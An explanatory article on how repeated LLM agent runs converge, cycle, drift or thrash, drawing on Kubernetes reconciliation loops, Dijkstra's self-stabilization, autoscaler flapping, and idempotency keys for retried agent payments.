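# Convergence and thrashing when repeated agent runs act on their own earlier outputs

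## Fixed points, cycles and drift in repeated agent runs

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps on its own. People often run the same agent repeatedly on the same material, so each run starts from what the earlier runs left. Suppose a software team tells an agent every night to "improve" the project's README, the text file that introduces the project to newcomers. After a month, the agent may have stopped making changes. It may instead be alternating endlessly between two wordings, "install the package" one night and "set up the package" the next. Or it may have made the file a little shorter and smoother each night, until a warning about an incompatible database version disappeared. The instruction is the same in all three cases, and each edit can look sensible on its own.

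Some projects already run similar agents. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) describes one that reviews and updates documentation daily. The project accepted 57 of the 59 changes the agent proposed, but that rate measures individual edits, not their combined effect over many runs. A companion agent simplifies documentation, so the two could in principle undo each other's work.

### Runs and the state between them

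Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as LLMs "autonomously using tools in a loop". A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the tool requests in the model's output and adds the results to the model's input. This repeats until the model or the harness stops it. A run is the whole process, from reading the instructions and the current state to stopping.

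An agent run can start without a person launching it. One example in Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* fetches the top bug from a tracker at 2 a.m. every day, attempts a fix and opens a draft change for review. Anthropic also lets users trigger runs from other programs or from events in a code repository, such as a new release.

The model normally stays the same from one night to the next, so a run influences later ones through its state, meaning whatever it leaves for the next run to read. This is often just the files it edited, but it may also include notes the agent wrote for later runs. Anthropic describes agents that keep a to-do list or a notes file outside the model's input and read it back after a reset. A coding setup documented by AI Engineer (2026), a conference for people who build such systems, had a feature list, a progress file, a repository and flags that record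 which features pass their tests. The team behind it stored the feature list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models overwrote JSON less often than ordinary formatted text.

State can also be a live system, such as a database or a running server. It may change between runs for reasons unrelated to the agent, and it may lack the version history that lets a team restore an old file.

### The process as an iterated map

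If x(t) is the state before run number t, repeated runs follow the rule

x(t+1) = F(x(t)).

F stands for everything that happens in a run: the model, the instructions, the tools, the harness and the settings for generating text. Changing the prompt therefore changes F, even if the model stays the same. If a person must approve each edit, that person is also part of F, and a rejected edit leaves x unchanged. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) uses the same rule for loops in which F inserts a text into a prompt and calls a model once. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) uses it for repeated bug-fixing, with a program as the state.

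A fixed point is a state x\* for which F(x\*) = x\*, so another run changes nothing. Convergence is the approach to a fixed point. A cycle is a sequence of two or more different states that the runs revisit in order. States that come before a fixed point or cycle and never return are transient. If the nightly README goes through versions A, B, C, D, C, D and so on, A and B are transient, and C and D form a cycle of length two.

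When F is deterministic and depends only on x, the runs must end in a fixed point or a cycle. Suppose there are N possible states, for instance all files below some maximum size. At least two of the first N + 1 states in the sequence must be identical. The same states follow both times, so the sequence repeats from there on. But a text of 1,000 characters drawn from 100 symbols has 10^2000 possible versions, so this argument gives no useful limit on how long the transient part lasts.

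Actual models can fall into repetition much sooner. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase their own paraphrases. In one example, about the US Senate filibuster, "as a safeguard to prevent" in the seventh version became "as a protection to stop" in the eighth. The ninth version matches the seventh except for one added word, "simple", so a strict comparison of files would miss this near-cycle.

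Drift is movement away from the intended state over many runs, with no return. It can be hard to see from one run to the next. A README that loses one per cent of its content in each nightly run changes little overnight, but after 100 runs it retains only 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, of the original. Tacheny measures the similarity of each text to the one before it and to the first. If the similarity to the previous text stays high while the similarity to the first keeps falling, the text is moving slowly in some direction. Whether that counts as drift depends on what the text was supposed to become, since a bad README ought to end up far from where it started. Drift can also end, since a file that has lost everything except its title may well be a fixed point.

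### When the next state is random

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Under greedy decoding the program always takes the most probable one, and F is then an ordinary function with a single output for each input. Most applications instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how often the less probable ones come up. The same README with the same instruction can then lead to different edits. F no longer gives one next state but a probability for each possible next state y:

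P(x(t+1) = y | x(t) = x).

Wang-Lin and colleagues treat this as a Markov transition kernel, so the probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the runs reached it.

An exact fixed point now has to meet a much stricter condition, which is that a run leaves the state unchanged with probability 1. An agent told to improve something will rarely meet it. If the agent leaves a good README alone with probability 0.95 each night, the chance that the file goes 30 nights without a change is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. A soft fixed point may still persist. This is a set S of closely similar states in which further runs make only small surface changes, so that a run starting in S ends in S with probability close to 1.

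In an example from Tacheny, a small model rewrote a sentence about music 50 times at a temperature of 0.8, each time with instructions to make it slightly more natural while keeping its meaning. From about the twentieth rewrite, the versions stayed within one cluster of similar meaning, apart from brief excursions. This was only one sequence of rewrites from one starting sentence. The clusters were also based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Changing a version number in a README may hardly change its embedding but make the installation instructions useless. Like fixed points, cycles can be approximate. When Wang and colleagues raised the temperature, they still found versions alternating between two groups of wordings.

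Randomness also affects where a loop ends up. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran pairs of loops from the same prompt for 30 steps without disturbing either. In the main setting, about 35 per cent of the pairs finished in different clusters. One sequence of runs is therefore weak evidence of where an agent usually ends up, and comparing two prompts requires several sequences for each.

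Some random changes are much easier to make than to reverse. If the database warning has a 1-in-200 chance of disappearing in any one run, and nothing else in the state contains the same information, it has about a 16 per cent chance of lasting a year of nightly runs. Once it is gone, later runs cannot restore it from the README, though they could restore it from the repository's history if the agent has access to that history and some reason to look.

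### Idempotent and convergent operations

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once:

F(F(x)) = F(x) for every x.

An operation F is idempotent if every output of F is already a fixed point. Changing a customer's address to a given street is idempotent, but placing an order is not, because repeating the request sends a second parcel. A convergent operation also reaches a state that it no longer changes, but it may take many steps to get there. For example, suppose a service has two servers running and needs five.

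| What each run does | Servers running, starting from 2 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Set the number to 5 | 2, 5, 5, 5, 5 | Idempotent, settles after one run |
| Start one if there are fewer than 5, stop one if there are more | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | Convergent, settles after three runs |
| Start one | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Keeps growing |
| Set the number to 2 if it is 5, otherwise to 5 | 2, 5, 2, 5, 2 | Cycle of length two |

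The operation in the second row is not idempotent, because applying it to 2 once gives 3 and applying it twice gives 4. It still reaches 5 from any starting number. The operation in the third row also passes through 5, but it does not compare the actual number with the required one.

System administrators worked with these ideas long before LLM agents existed. Cfengine is a program that configures computers according to a written description. Its *Convergence and Forced Operations* requires that a system normally be at a fixed point or return to one. The manual warns against commands that stop and restart a service on every pass. Such commands are convergent only when guarded by a condition such as "if something the service depends on has changed". Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, similarly compares the actual state with a declared desired state.

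The Free Software Foundation (2001) went further, writing that Cfengine "never makes it worse". This is a stronger claim than convergence in the mathematical sense. The administrator has declared the goal in advance, so a system that settles has also reached its goal, at least if the declaration is right. An agent told to "improve" a README has no such goal. "Sort the list of contributors by surname" would be idempotent, and "correct one spelling mistake, if there is one" would converge, but "add a useful example" would make the file longer every night.

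Two idempotent operations can produce a cycle when they alternate. If one agent changes every "log in" to "sign in" and another does the opposite, the text would settle after one run of either agent alone, but it keeps switching between the two terms when the agents take turns.

### One conversation, fresh runs and concurrent runs

The simplest way to repeat a task is within one conversation. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes a command that gives the model the same prompt at intervals during a session. The model's input then includes earlier attempts and earlier versions of the file as well as the current one. The rule x(t+1) = F(x(t)) therefore holds only if x includes the conversation transcript. The transcript grows with every turn, so it has no exact fixed point, although the file may have one.

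A model that can see its history can avoid repeating itself, but it may still not settle. Wang and colleagues supplied the previous paraphrase along with the current one and asked for a text that differed from both. The cycle of length two became a cycle of length three. How much history the harness retains also matters. Kaplanski inserted 400 tokens of foreign text into loops that keep their transcript. The insertion led to a lasting departure from the original cluster in about half of cases when the loop retained everything, and in about 36 per cent when it retained only the latest 12,000 characters. When a long conversation reaches the model's input limit, the harness may replace the transcript with a summary, a step known as compaction. Anthropic cautions that an overly aggressive summary can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later.

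Fresh runs start with an empty conversation and receive only the saved state. Examples are the nightly README agent and the bug-fixing experiments of Wang-Lin and colleagues, in which the model receives the current program but no earlier versions. A fresh run cannot detect that it is about to restore wording that last night's run removed, unless a note or change log records the removal. Adding such a log makes it part of x and changes the dynamics. This can help or hurt, because a mistaken note also passes from run to run.

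The simple rule no longer holds when runs overlap in time. Suppose two agents read the same README at midnight. One adds a section on security and saves the file at 12:05. The other, still working from the midnight version, rewords the introduction and saves the whole file at 12:10. The second save erases the security section, although neither agent chose to delete it. The outcome depends on the order of reads and writes as well as on what each run does. Two agents that would each settle on a stable version alone may keep overwriting each other when they run together.

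The term "thrashing" comes from memory paging in operating systems. *Thrashing* (Denning, 1968) used it for the collapse in performance when a computer moves too many blocks of data between main memory and slower storage. Among agents, thrashing means continued work without progress, because runs repeatedly make and undo changes or block one another. It can happen with one agent in a cycle or with hundreds at once.

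### Stability and correctness

The definitions so far don't depend on whether a state is correct. A state is correct if it meets the requirements, which someone has to supply from outside the loop, for example through a verifier such as a test suite. The README without its database warning may be stable and still mislead new users. The one that alternates between "install" and "set up" never settles, but both versions are correct, so the only harm is the money spent on the runs and the time spent reviewing them.

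Wang-Lin and colleagues found that the distinction matters for programs too. Their models repeatedly looked for bugs and fixed them without access to tests. Some of the resulting cycles contained only programs that passed the hidden tests, some only programs that failed, and some a mixture. In a mixed cycle of length two, the program is correct after every other run, so whether the user gets a working program depends on when the loop stops. The repair rate measures how often runs turn an incorrect program into a correct one, and the damage rate measures how often they do the reverse.

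A program can also reach a fixed point while the model is still proposing edits. In one version of the same experiments, the model had to quote the passage it was replacing. If it misquoted the passage, the harness could not find it and left the program unchanged. Under greedy decoding, every later run then produced the same failed edit. A harness that stops when the file stops changing would treat this job as finished.

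Kaplanski makes a similar point about factual claims, that a false statement can remain stable over many steps and still be false. Repeating the run cannot show whether a statement is true, so an outside check is needed. For the README, a test could run the installation commands each night and reject any edit that breaks them. The test would not catch the missing database warning unless somebody had thought to test the installation with the incompatible version.

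## Kubernetes controllers, a loop designed to settle

A Kubernetes user declares what should run on a cluster, which is a group of machines. If the declaration asks for five copies of a web server, programs called controllers start or stop copies until there are five. Each controller runs a reconciliation loop, which repeatedly compares the actual state with the declared one and acts on the difference. *Controllers*, a page of the Kubernetes documentation, uses a room thermostat as an example. Someone sets a temperature, and the thermostat keeps measuring the room and switching the heating on or off.

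One pass through this loop corresponds to a run, and the cluster is the state x. Unlike the nightly README agent, a controller has a target, set by the declaration, so it can detect when there is nothing left to do.

### One controller, step by step

Kubernetes runs programs in units called Pods, and a Pod usually holds one copy of a program. A ReplicaSet is a stored record of how many identical Pods there should be. Its "spec" field holds the desired number and its "status" field the number last observed. Kubebuilder's *What is a Controller*, part of the manual for a toolkit for writing controllers, follows the ReplicaSet controller through several passes. If the desired number is three and no Pods exist yet, the first pass goes like this:

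1. Read the spec, which gives 3.
2. List the Pods that belong to this ReplicaSet, which gives 0.
3. Subtract, which leaves 3 missing Pods.
4. Create three Pods.
5. Write the observed number into the status field.

The loop runs again as the Pods start. It now finds three Pods, so it only updates the status. If a user deletes Pod 1, the next pass counts two Pods and creates Pod 4. The controller would do the same no matter who deleted Pod 1 or why.

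To start a program, the controller sends a request to the API server, the only component that can change the stored records, as *Cache-Consistent Dynamic Load Balancing for Kubernetes Controllers* (2026) describes. Other components then pick a machine and start the program there, so the controller's action takes effect after a delay.

The Kubernetes documentation warns that a cluster may never reach a stable state, even if every controller works properly, because it could be changing at any time. A controller also keeps working toward the declared state when that state is a mistake. If a user sets a memory limit too low, the program keeps crashing and Kubernetes keeps restarting it until someone corrects the limit.

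### Acting on the state, not on messages

Kubernetes controllers are level-triggered, meaning they act on the current state, while an edge-triggered program acts on each message about a change. The terms come from hardware, where a device can signal a processor by holding a wire at a certain voltage or by changing the voltage.

Suppose three Pods are running and a user asks for two more, then for one fewer, so the target is four. An edge-triggered program receives the messages "add two" and "remove one". If the network loses the first message, the program ends up with two Pods. If the network delivers it twice, the program ends up with six. Later messages don't correct the error, because each one only adds to or subtracts from a number that is already wrong. A level-triggered controller reads the target and counts the Pods. A lost message can delay it, and a duplicate causes an extra check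 that leads to no change.

A level-triggered controller can also skip work. In Kubebuilder's example of a ReplicaSet with 1,000 Pods, an edge-triggered program might update the status 1,000 times as the Pods start, while a level-triggered one can wait, count the Pods once and write the total. If the user changes the target halfway through, the level-triggered program works toward the new target without first reaching the old one.

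Messages still help a controller start a pass quickly. Kubernetes controllers usually listen for changes and also list everything at intervals, in case they missed some. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a system for training LLM agents, manages its agent jobs this way. If the network fails, its records may differ from the cluster's state for a while, but the two converge when communication resumes.

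A loop that repairs its own mistakes also hides them. HackerNoon's *Level Triggering and Reconciliation in Kubernetes* quotes an account of Kubernetes bugs that had "gone unnoticed because the control loop is fundamentally stable". Some tasks can't work this way. A payment service has to act on individual requests, so it needs another way to recognise a repeated one, such as an idempotency key.

### Self-stabilization and convergent operations

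The theory is older than Kubernetes. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, asked whether machines that can each see only their neighbours could together recover from any error. In the designs he knew, a system that entered a bad state usually stayed there forever.

Dijkstra divided the possible states into legitimate and illegitimate ones and called a system self-stabilizing if it meets two main conditions, now known as closure and convergence:

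- **Closure:** every possible move from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state.
- **Convergence:** from any starting state, the system reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves.

Dijkstra's simplest solution places the machines in a ring, where each one holds a number and can read the number of its left-hand neighbour. The aim is that exactly one machine at a time may move. Machine 0 may move when its number equals its neighbour's, and it then adds 1. Any other machine may move when its number differs from its neighbour's, and it then copies that number. With three machines and the numbers 0, 1 and 2 (adding 1 to 2 gives 0), a faulty start can correct itself as follows:

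| Move | Numbers held by machines 0, 1, 2 | Machines that may move next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 2 | 1 and 2 (illegitimate) |
| Machine 1 copies | 0, 0, 2 | 2 |
| Machine 2 copies | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Machine 0 adds 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Machine 1 copies | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |

If machine 2 had moved first, the numbers would have been 0, 1, 1, which is also legitimate. Dijkstra's guarantee holds for every order of moves, so it is stronger than a high probability of recovery. A self-stabilizing system reaches correct behaviour and keeps it, but it does not have to stop. The ring never reaches a fixed point, because the right to move keeps travelling around it and the legitimate states form a cycle.

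Cfengine, the configuration program from the previous section, aims for a single target state. Burgess (2005), in *A Tiny Overview of Cfengine*, writes this state as q0 and requires of an operation O that

O(q) = q0 for any state q, and O(q0) = q0.

Convergence is stricter than idempotence. For example, removing blank lines from a configuration file is idempotent, but if the files on two computers contain different text, they will still differ afterwards. Writing a specified text into the file gives the same result on both. Burgess and Couch (2021), in *On system rollback and totalised fields*, trace convergent operations to multiplication by zero, which gives the same answer whatever the original number was. They also reject the common assumption that administrators can roll back any change, because multiplication by zero has no inverse and overwriting a file does not preserve its earlier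 contents.

In practice, one pass may not be enough, because something else can interfere before it finishes. Burgess therefore also describes convergence as a series of passes that only bring the system closer to its target. When the system reaches the target, Cfengine "becomes inert" (Burgess, 1998, *Computer Immunology*). Operations can run in any order if none affects what another sets. Cfengine also uses locks to keep two copies of its agent from working on the same task at once.

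### An autoscaler that flaps

An autoscaler is a controller whose target is a level of load instead of a number of Pods. By default, the Kubernetes autoscaler runs every 15 seconds and computes

desired replicas = current replicas × measured load ÷ target load, rounded up.

A replica is one of the identical Pods, and the load can be average processor use. In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 replicas run at 90 per cent load with a target of 75 per cent, so the formula gives 50 × 90 ÷ 75 = 60 replicas.

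If the total load is constant and divides evenly among the replicas, the autoscaler reaches the right number of replicas in one step. Let L be the total load and n the current number of replicas, so each carries L/n. With a target of T per replica, the formula gives n × (L/n) ÷ T = L/T, rounded up. In this example, L is 50 × 90 = 4,500, so the result is 4,500 ÷ 75 = 60. Because n cancels out, the autoscaler gets the same result from any starting number and again on the next pass. The formula is therefore idempotent under these conditions, and any instability must have another cause.

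The delay before new Pods start can cause the autoscaler to order too many. Suppose the target is 75 per cent load and the autoscaler has just ordered ten more Pods, but the original 50 are still doing all the work at 90 per cent. A naive second pass would compute 60 × 90 ÷ 75 = 72 and order another twelve. To prevent this, Kubernetes counts Pods that are not ready as having zero load when it considers scaling up. The average is then (50 × 90 + 10 × 0) ÷ 60 = 75 per cent, which matches the target, so the autoscaler adds no more.

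The load also fluctuates, which can keep the number of replicas changing. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* calls this "thrashing" or "flapping" and describes two settings that reduce it.

The first is a tolerance band. By default, the autoscaler does nothing if the measured load is within 10 per cent of the target, here between 67.5 and 82.5 per cent. If the total load varies between 4,400 and 4,600, the formula alone alternates between 59 and 62 replicas, but with the band an autoscaler that starts at 60 stays there. The band also makes the result less precise. At a constant load of 4,500, every number from 55 to 66 is a fixed point, so the result depends on where the autoscaler started. In a deployment of 1,000 replicas, 10 per cent is 100 Pods, and recent versions of Kubernetes let users set a narrower band for each autoscaler.

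Larger swings exceed the band. If the load alternates every minute between 4,500 and 3,600, the formula's result alternates between 60 and 48 replicas, and Kubernetes would repeatedly delete and recreate twelve Pods. The second setting, a stabilization window, lets the autoscaler scale down only to the highest replica count it has computed in the last five minutes. Here it stays at 60 and drops to 48 only after five minutes without a higher result. Scaling up has no such delay by default, because too few replicas can slow the service for users, while too many only cost money.

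### When two programs set the same field

Smoothing does not help when two programs have different targets. In a typical case, a manifest (a file that declares what should run) sets three replicas, and the autoscaler has raised the number to ten. When a developer changes something unrelated in the manifest and applies it again, Kubernetes cuts the number back to three, and the autoscaler has to raise it again under full load. This repeats with every release, although both programs work as designed.

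The solution is to remove the replica count from the manifest, but this can cause an outage. The default count is 1, so Kubernetes would shut down all Pods but one the next time somebody applies the file. The Kubernetes documentation therefore recommends first removing the count from the copy of the manifest that Kubernetes keeps in the cluster.

Kubernetes has two general protections against conflicting writes. One is optimistic concurrency control, which lets everyone read an object but rejects a write if the object has changed since the writer read it. *Kubernetes Reference*, an unofficial guide, explains that each object carries a version number that every write must include. If the number is out of date, the API server returns an error, and the program has to read the object again, recompute its change and retry. In the earlier example of two agents editing a README, this check would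 have rejected the second save, which erased the security section.

The version number check protects against accidental overwriting, but it doesn't stop two programs from repeatedly setting the same field to different values. A program that reads a value of ten and is configured to change it to three passes the check every time it writes with the correct version number.

The other protection, field ownership, deals with disagreements between programs. Kubernetes can record which program manages each field of an object. If another program tries to set that field to a different value, the API server reports a conflict, unless the request forces the change. Somebody then has to decide which program should control the field. Controllers use labels in a similar way for whole Pods, so the controller for one-off jobs does not delete a web server's Pods.

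One could instead ask a language model to merge conflicting changes. *S-Bus* (2026) compares the two approaches on 45 pairs of conflicting text edits. Version checks caught all 45 conflicts, and every retry succeeded. GPT-4o-mini merged each pair twice with the same prompt, and in two thirds of cases the two results had a word overlap below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Different wording does not make a merge wrong, and GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, but a loop can't easily reach a fixed point if merging the same changes produces different text each time.

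### Conditions for settling

These examples suggest five conditions under which a loop settles:

- There is a declared target.
- The loop takes no action when there is no difference from the target.
- Each action makes the difference smaller.
- Each field has one owner.
- The loop tolerates small errors, so that noise does not trigger action.

If the difference between the desired and actual state is a whole number, such as the number of missing Pods, and each action reduces it by at least one, a loop that starts with a difference of d needs at most d actions. This assumes that the loop measures the difference correctly and that nothing else changes the state faster than the loop can correct it.

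### A language model inside the loop

Some engineers have already replaced a controller's code with a model. Miracola's *Write a Kubernetes Controller With Zero Code* presented the idea as a thought experiment, and the company Upbound has since turned it into a tutorial, *Build an AI controller*. The tutorial's whole controller is a plain-English rule to set the number of replicas to three if it is lower and otherwise leave it unchanged. Whenever the web server's record changes, a tool called Crossplane sends the record to a model and applies the corrected manifest that the model returns. If a user cuts the number of replicas to one, the controller restores it to three within 30 to 60 seconds.

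This demonstrates a single repair and doesn't test stability over hundreds of passes. The rule would settle if a program executed it exactly, but the model writes out the manifest and could also change the program version or drop a setting. In 1998, Burgess objected to administration tools that replaced whole files to fix small faults, comparing this to being willing "to replace an arm in order to remove a wart". The model's own edit also changes the record, which can trigger another call. In *WatchOperation*, Upbound advises users who see too many calls to check for this.

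The tutorial's setup also bypasses field ownership. Crossplane forces its changes through and warns that this can cause conflicts with other controllers. If an autoscaler set the replica count to two at night, it and the model could keep undoing each other's changes. The program around the model causes this problem, and an ordinary controller that forced its changes would have it too.

Even the target can be uncertain. The tutorial suggests a rule that requires more replicas if a name "contains 'prod'". An ordinary program would apply this rule to a service called "product-search". A model might too, or it might interpret "prod" as "production" and not apply the rule.

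*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious version of this problem in Terraform, a program that compares a written description of cloud infrastructure with the actual infrastructure and changes the infrastructure to match. Engineers sometimes make an emergency fix directly in the cloud and forget to update the description. They call the resulting mismatch "drift", a different sense of the word from the gradual drift defined earlier. The next time someone runs Terraform, it removes the fix. The researchers built an agent, NSync, that updates the description instead.

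In a test on 372 such mismatches, NSync produced a correct description on 80 per cent of single attempts, compared with 49 per cent for a general-purpose agent. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The general agent relied on Terraform's own preview, which treats the old description as the target. It sometimes concluded that it should apply that description, which would have removed the fix it was supposed to record. NSync has a tool that lists only the resources that changed and where the description defines them. In one project, removing this tool cut the share of cases NSync solved in at least one of three attempts from 98 to 60 per cent.

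So a clearer comparison between the two states helped a lot, but NSync still got one attempt in five wrong. It also treats every change in the cloud as one to keep, though some are mistakes that Terraform should reverse. Only someone who knows why a change was made can decide whether to keep it or reverse it.

A loop can also fail because it misreads the actual state. In *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026), agents diagnosed faults in cloud systems while one of their tools silently returned empty text. A standard agent's success at locating faults fell from 22 to 11 per cent. The paper's own system must check each property in two different ways before concluding anything, and it raised average success across all tasks from 27 to 50 per cent with a broken tool. It scored only 44 per cent with working tools, so the exact figures probably don't mean much. But a controller that treats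 an empty log as evidence of a healthy server will stop too early, even if the rest of its loop works correctly.

The program around a model can supply a declared target, enforce field ownership and apply a numerical tolerance, but the model may still change a state that already matches the target, or make changes that don't bring the state closer to it. One response is to treat the model's output as a proposal. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) recommends letting the model's work vary but accepting a result as the next state only if it meets fixed conditions. *LLM-Driven Intent-Based Privacy-Aware Orchestration Across the Cloud-Edge Continuum* (2026) describes a system that checks proposed changes against its rules and discards or modifies those that break them, for example by placing a Pod on a machine without the required labels.

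For the tutorial's controller, such a check would confirm that only the number of replicas had changed, and that it had risen to three. But that check already contains the whole rule, so a few lines of ordinary code could replace the model. A model is more useful when nobody can specify the target that exactly, but then the check can cover only part of what matters.

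## Retried agents that repeat or change an action

A Kubernetes controller can count the existing Pods before it starts another, but an agent that pays bills may have no equally reliable way to check what it has already paid. Suppose an agent runs every night to pay a company's approved invoices. It asks a payment service to pay €480 for invoice 1042. The service makes the payment, but the connection breaks before the reply arrives, and the run ends with a timeout error. The company's records still list the invoice as unpaid, so the next run could pay it again.

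If the agent pays again, the supplier receives €960. If it doesn't, the supplier may receive nothing, because the agent would see the same timeout if the request had never arrived. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* lists three points at which a call can fail: while connecting, while the service is doing the work, or after the work but before the reply reaches the agent. The request may also still be in progress when the agent stops waiting.

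### Idempotency keys

If a client sends each payment request only once (at-most-once delivery), a lost request means a missing payment. Resending until a confirmation arrives (at-least-once delivery) avoids this, but can cause a second payment if only the reply was lost. Some networks and message queues also deliver the same request twice without any error.

The usual solution is at-least-once delivery with an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the client attaches to the request and reuses for every retry. Leach describes how the server handles three cases. If the key is new, it processes the request normally. If the first attempt stopped partway, it finishes the work. If the first attempt succeeded, it returns the stored result without acting again. The key makes a request such as "pay €480" idempotent for as long as the server stores the key.

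Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the rules for version 1 of its payment interface. Stripe saves the first response and returns it for later requests with the same key and parameters, even if that response was an error. It rejects requests that reuse the key with different parameters. Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours and then treats a request with that key as new, so an agent that runs nightly may lose this protection just as its next run starts. After 24 hours, Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises finding out what happened to the first request before sending another. Amazon Pay stores its keys indefinitely.

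### When the agent writes a different request

An ordinary program can retry by resending a saved request, but an agent usually writes a new one. It may change the payment note from "Invoice 1042" to "Payment for invoice 1042". If the invoice is in dollars, one run may convert the amount to €480.37 and the next may round it to €480.

These differences matter if the key is computed from the request. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, a guide for agent builders, recommends using a hash of the workflow ID, the task type and the request body as the key. A hash is a short code computed from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. If the second run rewords the note, the service receives a new key and pays again.

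*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents' tool calls vary when they repeat the same task under the same conditions. Six models each carried out 19 tasks ten times, producing 1,140 records of tool calls. The models were four versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, plus Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025. The tasks included sending an email, scheduling a meeting and calculating the value of an inventory. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models, which ran at temperature 1.0.

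Yagubyan compared the sequences of tool names in each pair of runs by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. The average similarity was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments, or values passed to the tools, were less similar, at 0.69. The argument score is the number of values two runs share at a step, divided by the number of different values they use between them. If both runs email Alice but write different subjects and texts, they share one value out of five and score 0.2. The score is zero when the runs call different tools, so some of the variation in arguments comes from variation in tools.

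Vague requests such as "Get me ready for the investor call" lowered the argument score to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for the other tasks. Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict whether the agents completed their tasks. That is reasonable for a single run, since a reminder works in either wording. But when the agent runs again, a rewording that keeps the same meaning still changes a hash, which can cause a second payment. Yagubyan did not test retries after failures, and newer models may vary less.

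### Keys from the task and step

A key based on the payment's purpose is safer. Stripe suggests something like a shopping cart ID, and the harness in this example could use "pay-invoice-1042". *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a similar method where the tool's definition lists the fields that go into the key. These could include the invoice number but leave out the note.

With a key like this, Stripe would reject a reworded retry because its parameters differ from the original. That prevents the second payment, but the agent still has to handle the error correctly. If it creates a new key to get past the error, the second payment can go through.

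Temporal, a system that runs multi-step programs and resumes them after crashes, can build the key from the IDs of the workflow run and the step. According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, this key stays the same across retries but differs between workflow runs, so it would not help if the nightly schedule started a separate workflow for the same invoice. Step numbers are also unreliable when an agent chooses its own steps. Yagubyan's models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences over ten runs of the same task, so step four might be a payment in one run and an email in the next.

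A key based on the invoice avoids both problems, but it can block a legitimate second payment, such as another instalment on the same invoice. It also works only if the service accepts keys. *Checkout*, agenticcommerce.dev's documentation of an interface for purchases through ChatGPT, lists the key as optional. The interface returns an error if an agent tries to complete a checkout session that is already complete, but a fresh run that opened a new session could still place a second order.

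### Replaying recorded decisions

Another remedy is to stop the agent from deciding again. Temporal records the result of each completed step and, when it reruns the program after a crash, uses those results instead of repeating the steps. If one step gets the payment amount and note from the model and a later step sends the payment, a retry sends the same request. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* similarly recommends generating a random key in one recorded step and using it in the next, because a key generated outside a recorded step would change on replay.

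The program can still crash after the payment succeeds but before it saves the result, in which case Temporal runs the payment step again. Temporal's documentation therefore also recommends idempotency keys. AWS offers a setting that records the start of a step before running it and does not repeat the step if something interrupts it. With retries switched off, this setting prevents a second payment, but an interruption just before the payment leaves the invoice unpaid.

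Replay also preserves mistakes. If the first run misread €480 as €840, the retry sends €840 too. The recorded decision can also be out of date, for example if the supplier has withdrawn the invoice since the first run.

### Checking before acting

An agent can also look up whether the payment went through before it tries again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents had instructions to do everything exactly once while using six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li made some requests fail and recorded every action the services actually carried out.

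When a service had acted and only the reply was lost, the six stronger models repeated the action in 0.5 per cent of cases, because they almost always checked first whether it had gone through. Two weaker models repeated it in 18 per cent of cases. But when the first request was still in progress, the stronger models repeated it in 56 per cent of cases. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests went through.

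Li proves that more careful checking cannot solve this. Suppose that when a request is lost, the agent always sends another within a time T, and that a completed action takes a time λ to show up in a lookup. If a request isn't lost but takes longer than T + λ to execute, then until the agent sends a second request, it sees exactly what it would see if the first had been lost. It therefore sends the second request, and the action happens twice.

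Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. When late requests always took 90 seconds and the harness waited 120 seconds before checking, the action happened exactly once in 99 per cent of cases. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, the action happened exactly once in only 84 per cent of cases, even with an hour's wait.

Keys worked better. At first, only the billing service and one social network accepted them. Li then changed the other services to accept keys too and ran four of the models again:

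| What happened to the request | Duplicates with keys on a few services | Duplicates with keys on every service |
|---|---|---|
| Service acted, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Service acted after the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached keys in 98 per cent of cases without a separate instruction. In the tests with late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from first attempts without a key and from two retries in which the agent made a new key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

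Li's agents could see the failed request in their conversation, but a fresh run can't unless the earlier run saved it. Stripe advises applications that retry after a restart to store the key. The harness would need to store the key before sending the request, since a crash could follow immediately.

A misleading lookup can lead to more duplicated actions than no lookup at all. On services without keys, the stronger models caused duplicates in 28 to 31 per cent of failures where they could look up past actions, but in only 13 per cent where they couldn't. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened.

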